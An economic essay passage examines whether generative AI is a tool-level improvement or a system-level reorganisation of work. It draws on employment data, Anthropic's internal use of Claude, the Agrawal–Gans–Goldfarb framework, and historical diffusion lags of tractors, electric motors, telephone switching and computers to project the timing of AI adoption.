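Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 percent relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations did not have a similar fall. The first version of the paper, from August 2025, reported 13 percent, and the November update revised the figure using newer data. The losses were in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, and wages hardly changed.

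A relative decline of 16 percent compares exposed jobs with unexposed ones, so the share of exposed jobs actually lost can differ. If a firm goes from 100 to 105 young workers in unexposed jobs and from 100 to 88 in exposed ones, the relative decline is 16 percent (88/105 = 0.84), but the absolute loss is 12 percent.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared exposed and unexposed jobs in the same firm and month, so problems affecting a whole firm cannot explain the result. But a shock could hit one kind of job across many firms. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and a change in American tax law that year made it more expensive to employ software developers. They replied that the pattern remains when they exclude technology firms and computing occupations, which answers much of this objection.

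Employment of young software developers peaked in late 2022 and then began to fall. According to Willison's chart of the Census data, only 3 to 5 percent of firms used AI to produce goods or services in late 2023. The Census question was narrow and may have missed other uses, and firms may have stopped hiring in anticipation of AI, but it is hard to see how AI could have caused much of the first year's decline. It is more likely to have contributed to the later decline.

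Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger, in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), found that from 2023 junior employment fell at American firms that had adopted AI relative to other firms, mostly because the adopters hired fewer people. But Esposito and Zhang, in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), found no relation between an industry's exposure to language models and its job creation or losses through the first quarter of 2026.

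These results conflict less than they seem to, because a fall in hiring for one age group in some occupations would barely affect total employment in an industry or average pay in Denmark. When telephone companies automated their exchanges, for example, they first hired fewer beginners, while the total number of operators kept rising for years. I think it is somewhat more likely that AI had reduced some entry-level hiring by 2025 than that it had no effect, but the 16 percent figure probably also reflects other causes.

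### Inside an AI developer

The firms that build AI use it very differently from the average employer. Claude wrote over 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a company securities filing reported by Infobae that October. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Its engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line.

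That is a system-level change in how engineers work, even if the exact numbers mean less than they seem to. The amount of code can overstate the gain in useful software, since a model can write long programs where a person would have written short ones. The gain also depends on how much of their time engineers spent writing code. If it used to take 30 percent of their time and now takes none, they can do at most 1.43 times as much work as before (1/0.7). To gain more, the company has to speed up design, review and testing too.

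The two figures are also hard to reconcile. If they measured code in the same way and Claude wrote exactly 90 percent of it, each Anthropic engineer would still be personally writing 4.5 times as much code as the total per engineer in 2024. That is very unlikely, so either Claude's share is well above 90 percent or the figures measure code differently.

In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. This comes closer to measuring reorganisation, because it concerns who directs the work rather than how much text they produce. But Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, people still supervised the work, and a project that Claude led could be a minor one. Neither the code figures nor the research estimate measures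 how much faster Anthropic makes progress, or how many fewer people it needs for a given result. Anthropic sells Claude and was preparing to sell shares, so it had reasons to choose impressive figures.

Even with a large discount, Anthropic differs sharply from other firms. The typical American firm does not use AI, and the typical firm that does uses it in three or fewer functions. Part of the difference is that code is already text on a computer and tests can catch many mistakes, which makes Frey's checking problem smaller. Anthropic's engineers also know the models unusually well and can use new ones before customers do. The company is young and has grown very quickly, so it had few old procedures to replace. Similarly, the best electric factories first appeared in fast-growing industries, where owners were building new plants anyway.

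## How to tell a better tool from a reorganised system

Generative AI has saved most firms a little time inside routines they already had. A few percent may be all it is worth to them. Or it may be what firms gain before they reorganise, as when factory owners first used motors to turn their old shafts. Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, economists at the University of Toronto, sort uses of AI into three kinds, which Gans explained in a 2023 interview with IESE Business School. Gaskell, in *To Gain From AI, We Need Systems Change*, gives the definitions from their book *Power and Prediction*:

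- A point solution improves a procedure that a firm already has, and the firm can adopt it without changing anything else.
- An application solution makes a new procedure possible, and the firm can again leave everything else alone.
- A system solution improves old procedures or creates new ones, but only if the firm also changes the procedures that depend on them.

Point and application solutions are tool-level changes, and system solutions are system-level changes.

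A tool-level change can still be worth a lot. VentureBeat's *How AI adoption has yet to reveal its real potential* gives the example of Verafin, a Canadian fraud-detection company that uses AI and was bought by Nasdaq in 2020 for $2.75 billion. Banks had always tried to predict fraud, so they could replace their old software with Verafin's and change little else. An insurer could use AI either as a better tool or to change its business. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's interview *Power and prediction*, Goldfarb points out that an insurer able to predict leaky pipes can just adjust its prices. It could also offer customers a lower price if they let it monitor or repair their pipes, but then it would be running a different kind of business.

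### Why linked decisions slow a firm down

*AI Adoption and System-Wide Change* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2021) models a firm that makes two decisions. In its example, one manager at a retailer recommends products to customers and another decides what to stock. Without AI, the first manager recommends the bestseller to everyone, which is right for a share ρ of customers, and the second stocks accordingly. With AI, the recommendation is right for every customer, but it varies, and the second manager cannot see it.

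A correct recommendation is worth α by itself, stock that matches the recommendation is worth γ, and getting both right at once is worth β, which is more than α and γ together. The letter m, between 0 and 1, measures how far each decision pays off independently of the other. The firm's expected return is then

without AI: m(ρα + γ) + (1 − m)ρβ

with AI, stock manager not told: m(α + ργ) + (1 − m)ρβ

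with AI, stock manager told: m(α + γ) + (1 − m)β − (1 − ρ)c

where c is the cost of telling the stock manager about a recommendation other than the bestseller. Suppose that ρ is 0.6, α is 40, γ is 30, β is 100 and c is 10:

| | Independent decisions (m = 1) | Tightly linked decisions (m = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 54 | 60 |
| With AI, stock manager not told | 58 | 60 |
| With AI, stock manager told | 66 | 96 |

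In the tightly linked firm, a perfect AI adds nothing by itself, because the right product is in stock no more often than before. Once the firm connects the two decisions, it gains far more than the other firm does. Agrawal and colleagues compare Amazon, where a customer may well buy a second-best product that is in stock, with Stitch Fix, which posts clothes to customers and earns little from those they return.

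The model shows what a firm has to change but not how long the change takes, because its firm reorganises as soon as messages are cheap enough. The model also treats AI as a way of making prediction cheaper, which describes a fraud filter better than the agents of 2026. The argument about linked decisions still applies to agents, because a firm has to coordinate their work with everyone else's.

Reorganising is harder when people want different things. In *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb discuss an AI model that Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer built from 246,265 emergency visits to a large hospital. The model predicted heart attacks substantially better than the doctors. A doctor can send a patient home, order a stress test for about $4,000, or go straight to catheterisation, a definitive but invasive test,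 for about $28,000.

Agrawal and colleagues assigned rough payoffs to each choice. If a patient has a 15 percent chance of a heart attack, both doctors and administrators prefer to start with the stress test. At 50 percent, doctors still prefer it, but administrators would rather skip it. Better predictions move some patients from the first group to the second, which creates a dispute and may lead the administrators to do without the AI. The payoffs are illustrative, so the example shows that such a conflict is possible, not that it is common.

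Evidence from real organisations is more persuasive. Agrawal and colleagues cite a study by Dranove and others of hospitals that adopted electronic medical records. Hospitals with few health technology workers nearby still had substantially higher costs six years later, with little benefit. Goldfarb gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which used an AI model to decide where to dig for lead pipes and found them about 80 percent of the time. After residents of other streets complained, politicians overruled the model, and the success rate fell to 20 percent. A judge later ordered the city to follow the model's predictions.

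### Why a small gain proves little

Economists call two things complementary when doing more of one raises the return from doing more of the other (*The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, a review of studies of organisations). In *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing*, Milgrom and Roberts (1990) used this idea to explain why manufacturers were giving up mass production. The new kind of firm made many products, responded quickly to the market, and combined advanced equipment with new forms of organisation. Their method works even when firms cannot adjust in small, smooth steps, as when they decide whether to rebuild a factory.

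The following figures for a firm's output are illustrative:

| | Old organisation | New organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Old tool | 100 | 90 |
| New tool | 105 | 150 |

The new tool adds 5 to output in the old organisation and 60 in the new one. The difference of 55 measures how strongly the tool and the new organisation complement each other. A manager who tests one change at a time will find that the tool helps slightly and reorganising lowers output. She may then keep the tool and drop the reorganisation, although doing both would raise output by half.

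Now suppose instead that reorganising lowers output by 10 whichever tool the firm uses. The figure of 150 becomes 95 and the other three stay the same. A firm that buys only the tool gains 5 percent in either case. Even a perfect randomised trial of the tool would measure the same 5 percent gain in both cases, because it would not test the new tool together with the reorganisation, which is the only combination whose output differs.

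Averages across firms are hardly more informative early on. If 2 percent of adopters have reorganised, the average gain is 5.9 percent if reorganising brings a large gain and 4.8 percent if it does not. Surveys of executives are much too imprecise to detect that difference. The dip at the start of a productivity J-curve would also pull the average down.

A better approach is to compare firms that have reorganised with firms that have only bought the tool. Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt did this for computers in the mid-1990s, when hundreds of large firms had changed how they worked. The comparison is harder for generative AI because few firms have reorganised around it, and the clearest example, Anthropic, is very unlike other firms.

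Goldfarb says that he and his co-authors faced the same uncertainty in 2021, when most firms' gains from AI had been disappointing. Either AI was less important than they had thought, or firms had not yet built the systems it needed. They preferred the second explanation, partly because steam, electricity and computing had also started slowly. This is weak evidence, because many inventions that never became important also began with small gains.

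### Payroll data that fit both explanations

Esposito and Zhang met this problem in their November 2026 study of American payrolls. In their model, AI changes paid work in two ways. Existing firms use it to make the same products with less labour, and entrepreneurs use it to start projects that would not have been worth trying before. A firm gives a task to AI when

cost of computing + wage × time spent checking ≤ wage × time the task takes a person

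In the main version, checking the AI's work takes a fifth of the time a person would need to do the task. If the person would cost $50, checking costs $10, so the firm uses AI when the computing costs $40 or less.

Existing firms can save labour quickly, but they need time to find more customers. If AI cuts the hours needed for each unit of output by 5 percent and sales stay the same, paid hours fall by 5 percent. They recover once sales have grown by about 5.3 percent or new products have created enough work to replace the lost hours. New products take longer to add paid work because founders do most of the early work themselves and hire later.

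Esposito and Zhang simulated a 50 percent rise in the efficiency of AI computing together with a 25 percent fall in the basic effort needed to start a project. In the table, "slow" adjustment means that sales of existing products take about three and a half years to move halfway to their new target.

| How the efficiency gain arrives | How existing products adjust | Largest fall in paid hours (%) | Years until hours recover |
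|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | Immediately | 0.07 | 4.1 |
| All at once | Slowly | 4.58 | 3.1 |
| Over two years | Slowly | 1.09 | 4.3 |
| Over seven years | Slowly | 0.23 | 6.9 |

With slow adjustment, paid hours are about 0.3 percent above their starting level after 15 years, whether the gain arrives at once or over seven years. But if people choose noticeably more leisure as their incomes rise, hours are still about 0.5 percent below that level after 15 years, although consumption is 5.5 percent higher. A lasting fall in hours would therefore not always mean that people had lost work they wanted.

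Esposito and Zhang then compared 72 industries, using government records of jobs gained and lost at individual workplaces between late 2022 and the first quarter of 2026. They measured exposure by the share of an industry's tasks that a language model, or software built on one, could help people do in half the time. All figures are percentages of each industry's employment in 2019:

| Change in jobs | Typical industry | Extra change if one standard deviation more exposed | Standard error |
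|---|---|---|---|
| At new workplaces | +16.2 | +0.24 | 1.91 |
| At existing workplaces, including closures | −13.6 | −1.09 | 1.85 |
| Total | +2.6 | −0.85 | 0.98 |

None of the extra changes is clearly different from zero. Esposito and Zhang say their model predicts this if AI's gains spread over about seven years, but that it is "also what no effect on payroll would look like". The data are evidence mainly against a sudden large shock, which would have cut hours by more than 4 percent.

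Even their more cautious conclusion needs qualification. The margin of error on the total runs from roughly −2.8 to +1.1, so more exposed industries could have lost a noticeable number of jobs without the study detecting it. Esposito and Zhang chose the size of the efficiency gain instead of estimating it, and a larger gain would presumably cause a deeper dip. Their model also treats the economy as a whole, so it does not predict how much exposed industries should differ from others. The simulations show that a useful technology could leave payrolls almost unchanged for years, but they are not evidence that AI is such a technology.

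Industry employment would be a poor measure of reorganisation even if it had changed. It can fall because a tool does one task more cheaply, and it can hold steady while firms completely rearrange who does what.

### Signs that might have given warning

To be useful, an early sign of system-level change should have appeared in the historical cases well before the large effects did. Five possible signs are redesigned workplaces, growth of new firms, gains across many industries, falling capital per unit of output, and new kinds of work.

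Redesigned workplaces gave the longest warning. A few manufacturers were using unit drive before 1900, about twenty years before the productivity surge. But nobody counted these factories, and an observer at the time could not have been sure that others would follow. On farms, the equivalent was giving up horses altogether. Most farms with tractors still kept work animals in 1940, so this sign came after tractors had taken over most of the pulling but before more than half of the labour savings. With computers, redesign would have given almost no warning, because firms did not spend much more on it until the mid-1990s, when the surge began. Most surveys on AI record whether a firm uses it. It would be more informative to record whether the firm has since removed a step, an approval or a handover between departments.

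Job growth at new firms is weaker evidence of a reorganised system than it seems. In Esposito and Zhang's figures for the computer era, firms in their first year added an average of 2.8 million jobs a year between 1982 and 1998, while older firms lost almost a million on balance. By 1998, firms that had started in 1978 or later had 42 percent of all payroll jobs. But a firm in its first year can only add jobs, so the first figure would be positive in any period, and twenty years of ordinary turnover would give newer firms a large share of jobs with or without computers.

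The comparison of industries is a better test, but its results are mixed. By 1982, industries one standard deviation more exposed to automation patents had lost additional jobs at their older firms, equal to 5 percent of 1978 employment. Newer firms in those industries seemed to make up some of the loss by 1998, but the margin of error was larger than the gain. The early loss is also doubtful evidence about computers, because 1982 was a recession year and the IBM personal computer went on sale only in 1981.

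Counting new firms would have failed to identify a reorganised system in other cases. AT&T automated its own exchanges, and the tractor led to fewer farms. The number of tractor makers soared, but it fell back long before farms changed.

Some evidence suggests that AI is already helping people start firms. Esposito and Zhang cite a study by Marchesi and Tang, who found that after ChatGPT's release the number of new firms rose by more than 10 percent in industries where AI could help most with founding a business. Another study, by Bena, Bian and Giannetti, estimated the increase at about 20 percent and found that the new firms were smaller than before. Marchesi and Tang also found that the new firms were more likely to survive and grow, which suggests AI did more than make it easier to write a plan and fill in the forms.

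Many of these businesses may not show up in payroll data for some time. The number of American businesses without employees rose by 1.56 million in 2024, while private payrolls grew by 0.89 million jobs. Most such businesses are part-time, and the count does not show whether AI contributed to the increase. In Esposito and Zhang's simulations, recording new work one to three years late makes a 0.23 percent dip look like one of 0.6 to 1.0 percent.

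Gains across many industries would have confirmed the effect of electrification but not predicted it, because productivity growth rose across almost every manufacturing group only during the surge itself. Someone looking for broad gains would also have missed the cotton picker, which transformed a single crop. Broad gains don't prove that firms have reorganised, either. If a new tool raised productivity by 5 percent in every industry over ten years, productivity growth would be about half a percentage point a year higher everywhere, even if every firm still worked in the old way.

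Capital per unit of output could have made electrification look like a waste of money in 1919. In American manufacturing, the ratio had risen by about a fifth since 1909, partly because factories kept their shafts after buying motors, but it then fell by about a third in the 1920s. Spending on data centres could now raise the ratio in the same way, so a rise would not be evidence against AI. A fall would be more informative, although it can also happen in an ordinary boom, when firms use their existing equipment more fully.

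New kinds of work matter over long periods. Esposito and Zhang cite an estimate by David Autor and colleagues that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had job titles that had not existed in 1940. But counting new titles is an unreliable measure over a single decade. In Autor's data, the share of work in titles added during the previous decade rose from 3.8 percent in 1990 to 11.4 percent in 2000. Jeffrey Lin, an economist who used different lists of titles, found that the share fell from 8.2 to 4.4 percent between the same years. Statisticians also add a title only after people hold the job. And displaced workers often move into old occupations, as young women did when they took restaurant jobs after telephone companies stopped hiring them.

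The most useful warnings came from decisions about new investment. Horse breeders cut back while the number of working horses was still rising, and the best electric factories appeared in industries that were building new plants anyway. For AI, the closest equivalent is how new firms organise their work. Agrawal and colleagues expect start-ups to lead the way because they have no old system to replace. New firms are usually small with or without AI, so they should be compared with firms that were the same age, in the same industry, ten years ago. If firms founded since 2023 need far fewer people for the same revenue, or divide the work differently, that would be better evidence of reorganisation than any average across existing firms.

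### Task, firm or economy

It is much easier to tell a better tool from a reorganised system in hindsight. When the Ponemah mill put motors in its basement, nobody could tell from the motors whether factories would later be rebuilt around them. The answer also depends on whether one looks at a job, a company or the whole economy. Automatic telephone exchanges abolished operators' jobs and made AT&T change much else, but they barely changed the share of young women in work. Claude has changed how Anthropic's engineers work without changing much about the American economy. Esposito and Zhang point out that even a single job can be too large a unit, because an analyst may keep the same title while moving from writing reports to checking those written by AI.

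These are good reasons to say which level one means before looking at the evidence, but the distinction is still useful. One test that people can apply at the time is whether a firm could remove the technology next month and carry on much as before. Ponemah could have, because its old shafts still ran the looms, but a factory built without shafts could not. The test can mislead when a firm depends on a tool only because everyone who knew the old method has left.

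Many tool-level changes can also add up to a system-level one that nobody designed. Suppose a cotton plantation keeps as many families all year as it needs in its busiest season. In this illustrative example, each new technology replaces work in one season only:

| | Spring planting | Weeding | Picking | Families kept all year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All by hand | 14 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| Tractor added | 2 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
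| Mechanical picker added | 2 | 18 | 2 | 18 |
| Herbicides added | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The tractor and the picker together reduce the number of tenant families a planter needs by two, and herbicides then reduce it by sixteen more. Each is a point solution when he buys it. Once he has all three, he has no reason to offer year-long contracts, and the arrangement of tenants and cabins no longer serves a purpose. Something similar could happen at the lenders Mary Daly described, where AI speeds up each step of a loan application. If AI became reliable enough at every step, including the final check, the lender would no longer need to pass the file from person to person.

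A firm can reach a new system in this way only if no step leaves it worse off. In the earlier table of tools and organisations, a firm that buys the tool first and then reorganises goes from 100 to 105 to 150, but one that reorganises first drops to 90 before reaching 150. In Feigenbaum and Gross's telephone model, automating only the switchboard can also leave the firm worse off.

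## How long substitution took in each case and what that predicts

In the five historical cases, large effects appeared 24 to 43 years after the technology first worked, but only 12 to 28 years after typical buyers could get a version that suited their main work. A forecast for AI depends heavily on which starting point it uses.

| | Working technology | First usable product | Half diffusion | Large effect visible | Years from working technology | Years from usable product |
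|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm tractor | 1902 | 1925 | 1934 (horsepower), 1951 (farms) | about 1945 | 43 | 20 |
| Cotton picker | 1936 | 1948 | about 1959 | about 1960 | 24 | 12 |
| Factory motor | 1883 | 1892 | 1919 | about 1920 | 37 | 28 |
| Telephone switching | 1892 | 1919 | about 1936 | about 1935 | 43 | 16 |
| Computer | 1971 | 1981 | about 1997 | about 1995 | 24 | 14 |

Most of the half-diffusion dates are interpolations. The date for computers uses Census figures that Esposito and Zhang collected: 46 percent of employed adults used a computer at work in 1993 and 56 percent in 2003.

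The dates for large effects are even less precise. About half of the tractor's labour saving had come by 1945, and most Southern cotton pickers lost their work after 1959. The number of telephone operators fell between the censuses of 1930 and 1940, so the date used, 1935, is the midpoint. For motors and computers, the date is the start of a productivity surge, which is a sign of restructuring but may have other causes.

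The average lag is 34 years from the working technology and 18 years from the usable product, so nearly half of the lag came before most buyers had anything worth buying. But the date a product became usable is judged in hindsight and is easy to move. The table uses 1892 for motors, when the alternating-current motor went on sale. If we count a motor as usable only once electricity was affordable, the date becomes about 1917 and the lag falls from 28 years to 3.

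### What slowed each technology

No study has measured the causes of delay on one scale, so these ratings are rough judgements from the evidence on each case.

| Cause of delay | Tractor | Cotton picker | Motor | Switching | Computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology still improving | large | large | some | large | large |
| Cheap labour | large | large | some | little | unclear |
| Durable old equipment | some | little | large | unclear | little |
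| Bottleneck task | large | large | little | little | unclear |
| Need to reorganise | little | some | large | large | large |

Improvement in the technology itself was the only factor that affected how long substitution took in every case. Writers on AI usually explain delays by the need to reorganise work, but that explains little of how long the tractor took to spread, because a wheat farmer could hitch one to implements he already owned. Reorganisation mattered most where one machine's work was connected to everything around it, as in a factory, a telephone network or an office.

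Wages often rose just before the fast phase of substitution. Farm wages doubled in the 1940s, and industrial wages jumped before the factory boom of the 1920s. AT&T is the exception, since city size predicted automation much better than a shortage of young female workers did.

The picker and the computer had the shortest lags from either starting point, and neither had to displace much durable equipment. Motors and tractors had the longest lags after a usable product appeared, and they competed with steam plants and horses that could still work for years. The economics of old capital would predict this pattern, but five cases are too few to separate its effect from the other differences between them.

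### Large effects near half diffusion

Pethokoukis, summarising David, notes that electric lighting and motors passed 50 percent diffusion in the 1920s, when productivity responded. The other cases seem to fit this pattern. In the table, pickers, motors, switching and computers each reached half diffusion within two years of their large effect. The tractor fits if its date falls between the two measures, in the early 1940s.

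Steam does not fit this pattern. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, reports that steam caught up with water as a source of power in Britain in 1830 but added most to productivity growth in the third quarter of the nineteenth century, at least twenty years later. In 1830 all of Britain's steam engines made up only about 1.5 percent of its capital stock, so steam had half of a very small market.

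Simple arithmetic would also produce much of the pattern. Suppose that each firm raises its output by 10 percent, once, when it adopts a technology, and that adoption follows a logistic curve with slope b. If p is the share of firms that have adopted, then

yearly addition to growth = 0.10 × b × p(1 − p)

With b at 0.2, which means adoption takes 22 years to rise from 10% to 90% of firms, the technology adds 0.18 percentage points to growth when a tenth of firms have it and 0.5 points when half do. The effect peaks at half, without any threshold or reorganisation, because adoption is fastest then.

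The same formula implies that AI should affect productivity well before half of firms use it. At 24 percent of firms, the share in October 2026, the yearly effect should already be 73 percent of its peak. At the end of 2025, when the share was about 17 percent, the formula gives 56 percent, but no clear effect was visible in national productivity. Either adopters had gained little, or their gains come well after adoption. In both cases, the number of adopters is a poor guide to when productivity will rise.

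A large effect on one occupation can also be hard to see nationally. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, imagine self-driving vehicles cutting the number of American drivers from 3.5 million to 1.5 million. This would raise labour productivity by 1.7 percent, or 0.17 percentage points a year if the change took ten years. Several changes of that size would have to overlap before anyone could find them in the national figures.

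### Cases chosen in hindsight

The half-diffusion dates are based on different measures that are easy to confuse: horsepower, farms, bales of cotton, telephones and workers. Axios' *There is no productivity crisis, experts say* (2018) reports that at least half of American factories had no electricity until 1919, but Devine's figure for that year is for drive capacity, not factories. For tractors, a similar change of measure moved the halfway date by 17 years.

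A more serious problem is that people study these technologies because they succeeded. Suppose ten technologies each reach a quarter of firms, and six transform their industries after 20 years while four stall. A historian who looks only at the six will find a reliable 20-year lag, but someone watching all ten at the start should have given each a 60 percent chance of success. We therefore can't use the five cases to estimate how likely AI is to restructure the economy, only roughly how long it might take if it does.

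A widely adopted technology can still be replaced. American canals spread along an almost perfect S-curve, and then railways made them redundant. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) suggests that a later kind of AI could do the same to today's language models. That would be bad for the models' owners, but the economy might restructure sooner as a result.

These cases probably also create a bias in the other direction, by making delay look normal. Economic historians wrote so much about tractors and motors because their slow spread was a puzzle. Cars and hybrid corn spread much faster, the corn partly because, as Stokey points out, it needed no investment in equipment.

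### Whether the lags are getting shorter

Crafts puts the lag at about 80 years for steam, counting from James Watt's 1769 engine, and about 40 for electricity, counting from the first commercial power stations. Computing looks fast by comparison, at 24 years. Kishtainy suggests that, if computing is a guide, AI may have its effect sooner than earlier technologies did.

The trend depends on the date chosen for the start of computing. Companies were already buying computers in the mid-1950s, and counting from then gives a lag of about 40 years, the same as for electricity. The microprocessor is a reasonable starting point for the personal computer, but it resembles the small electric motor more than the first power station.

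Crafts's estimates of how much each technology added to growth are more useful. These come from Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*:

| Technology | Period | Added to growth (percentage points a year) | Share of growth in output per person (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.008 | 4 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.012 | 2 |
| | 1830–1860 | 0.26 | 24 |
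| Electricity, US | 1899–1929 | 0.56 | 28 |
| | 1919–1929 | 0.98 | 47 |
| Computing and communications, US | 1974–1990 | 0.69 | 30 |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.79 | 55 |
| | 1996–2000 | 1.86 | 56 |

By this measure, computing was adding more to growth at the time of Solow's complaint than steam did in any period in the table. Statisticians adjust computer prices for quality but have no such price series for steam engines or motors. Without that adjustment, computing's figures before 1995 would be a little under 0.2 points lower, which is close to electricity's for 1899 to 1929.

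The electricity figure for the 1920s is less certain. About 0.7 of the 0.98 points come from David and Wright's comparison of industries, which is weak evidence of causation. Without those 0.7 points, the estimate for electricity's best decade falls to about 0.3 points a year.

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) provides the best-known evidence that technologies now spread faster. It estimated how long each of 15 technologies took to arrive in 166 countries from the shape of its usage curve in each country. The average was 47 years and the median 35. A technology invented ten years later took 4.3 fewer years to arrive on average, a trend that had held for two centuries.

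They warned that the trend "cannot go on forever", and it has nearly reached its limit. Fink and colleagues estimate an average lag of only 6 years for the internet, which they date to 1983. If the lag kept falling by 4.3 years per decade, it would reach zero for technologies invented around 1997 and be negative for language models, which is impossible. The speed-up also isn't universal. By the same estimates, electric cars took 37 years from a 1973 prototype, and solar power took 56 years from the first silicon cell.

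These lags measure only when a technology arrives in a country. Tractors took an average of 65 years to arrive, about twice as long as their use in the United States took to grow from 10 to 90 percent of its eventual level. ChatGPT was available in most countries almost at once, so the arrival lag for AI is close to zero and is little help in predicting when firms will change.

### Technologies at the same age

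Esposito and Zhang avoid this problem by comparing use at work. For each technology, they date a breakthrough, a first usable product and a mass standard. For computing, these are the microprocessor in 1971, the first mass-market personal computers in 1977 and the IBM PC in 1981. For AI, they choose the image-recognition program AlexNet in 2012, the language model GPT-2 in 2019 and ChatGPT in 2022. Both technologies took about six years to go from breakthrough to product and about four more to reach a standard. Electricity took fourteen years to reach its first product, which they take to be the Niagara transmission line of 1896.

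They then count the years from the first usable product:

| Technology | Employed adults using it at work |
|---|---|
| Personal computer, from 1977 | 25% after 7 years, 46% after 16, 56% after 26 |
| Internet, from 1995 | 16% after 2 years, 26% after 5, 42% after 6 and after 8 |
| Generative AI, from 2019 | 33% after 5 years, 45% after 7 |

By this count, AI has spread much faster than the personal computer and about as fast as the internet. But counting from GPT-2 understates AI's relative speed, because hardly anyone could have used GPT-2 for office work. Counting from the product that became the mass-market standard, AI took under four years to reach 45 percent adoption, while the computer took twelve to reach 46 percent.

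Two technologies can reach the same share of workers but be used to different degrees. An employer in 1984 had to buy a computer before anyone could work on it, whereas an employee can try a chatbot for free. Adoption is also hard to forecast. Internet use at work rose by 16 percentage points in about a year, though a change in the surveys may explain part of the rise, and then did not grow between 2001 and 2003.

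### Productivity waves eighty years apart

Chad Syverson's *Why Is Productivity Growth Slow?* (2018) compares American productivity growth from 1890 to 1940 with growth since 1970. His earlier comment, *Will History Repeat Itself?* (2013), points out that the slowdown of 2004 to 2012 had a counterpart at roughly the same stage of electrification, after which growth picked up again.

With a gap of eighty years, a second surge should have begun in about 2013. There was little sign of it by 2017, as measured total factor productivity (TFP) growth had averaged only 0.40 percent a year since 2005. The comparison is good evidence that a slowdown midway through a technology's spread can end, but it did not predict when this one would.

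David's version of the analogy did no better on timing. He noted that an observer in 1900 was as far from Edison's lamp and first power stations as David was, in 1990, from Intel's early memory chips and microprocessor. This places computing about ninety years behind electricity. Taken literally, the analogy puts the computer surge in about 2010, fifteen years after it actually started.

According to *General Purpose Technologies*, firms and households adopted electricity more broadly than information technology, and the productivity slowdown was larger in the computer era than in the electricity era.

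Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson found that past productivity growth is a poor guide to future growth. In American data from 1948 to 2016, labour productivity growth in one decade explained less than 1 percent of the variation in the next. The period contains only about seven separate decades, so they could have missed a moderate relationship. Still, there is little reason to expect slow growth in the 2030s because growth has been slow since 2005, or a surge because past growth followed a wave pattern.

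### A projection for AI

The share of American employers using AI rose from about 17 to 24 percent in the 11 months to October 2026. If use follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, two points are enough to calculate the slope:

b = [ln(0.24/0.76) − ln(0.17/0.83)] / (11/12) ≈ 0.47

At that rate, half of firms would use AI in about 2.4 years and 90 percent in about 7. Going from 10 to 90 percent would take 9 years, less than in any of the five historical cases. The table also shows what happens if AI adoption slows to a more ordinary pace.

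| 10–90 lag | Half of firms | 90 percent of firms |
|---|---|---|
| 9 years (current pace) | early 2029 | late 2033 |
| 15 years | 2030 | 2038 |
| 30 years | 2034 | 2049 |

The method overestimated the spread of computers at work. The share of workers using one rose from 25 percent in 1984 to 46 percent in 1993, which gives a slope of 0.10. Projecting forward from 1993 at that slope gives 71 percent by 2003, but the actual figure was 56 percent.

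The most likely reason is that the ceiling was below 100 percent. AI's ceiling is unknown. If only 80 percent of firms will ever use it, the same two survey results imply that half of all firms will use it in 2.7 years, hardly different from before. If the ceiling is 50 percent, growth will flatten within four years and use will never quite reach half. The data so far fit all three curves equally well. A ceiling well below 100 percent is quite possible because so many American firms have fewer than five employees.

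The forecast also depends on which survey question is used. On the Census Bureau's older, narrower question, the share rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to 10 percent in October 2025. That gives a similar slope, 0.51, but the share would reach half of firms in early 2030. A forecaster who mistakenly combined the 10 percent from the old question with the 24 percent from the new one would get a slope of 1.04 and expect the share to reach half by late 2027.

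The share of workers who use AI follows a slower curve. It rose from 33 percent in mid-2024 to 45 percent two years later, which gives a slope of about 0.25 and a 10–90 lag of about 17 years. On this curve, half of workers would use AI by early 2027 and 90 percent by late 2035. Both measures rise more slowly than AI's efficiency gain in Esposito and Zhang's main simulation, which has a 10–90 lag of about five years. A slower gain would make their predicted dip in paid hours even harder to detect.

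None of these curves measures how much people use AI. Use per firm could keep rising long after the number of firms using it has levelled off.

Restructuring would come later than adoption. Brynjolfsson and Hitt found that the gains from computers built up over five to seven years within a firm, and Elsie Peng found clear gains at the industry level only after eight. If firms reorganise five to eight years after they adopt AI, half of them will have done so between 2034 and 2037 if adoption continues at its current pace, or between about 2036 and 2043 if it follows historical rates. These dates assume that every adopter eventually reorganises, which is optimistic because many use AI for only a few things.

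The five cases give a cruder check. Adding their lags of 12 to 28 years to the release of ChatGPT in 2022 gives a range of 2034 to 2050. If the first usable product was instead the agents of 2026, the range is 2038 to 2054. The agreement with the other method is mildly reassuring, but both methods rely partly on evidence from computers.

### Flows to watch

Stallion registrations peaked around 1915, eight years before the number of working horses and mules did. A forecaster looking for a similar early warning about AI should start with the hiring of beginners in each occupation, where Esposito and Zhang expect any effect to appear before it reaches industry payrolls. They cite a tracker from Revelio Labs, a workforce-data company, which in August 2026 put job postings in the occupations most exposed to AI 29 percent below those in the least exposed. Postings are an imperfect measure of hiring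 because firms also recruit through referrals and internal moves.

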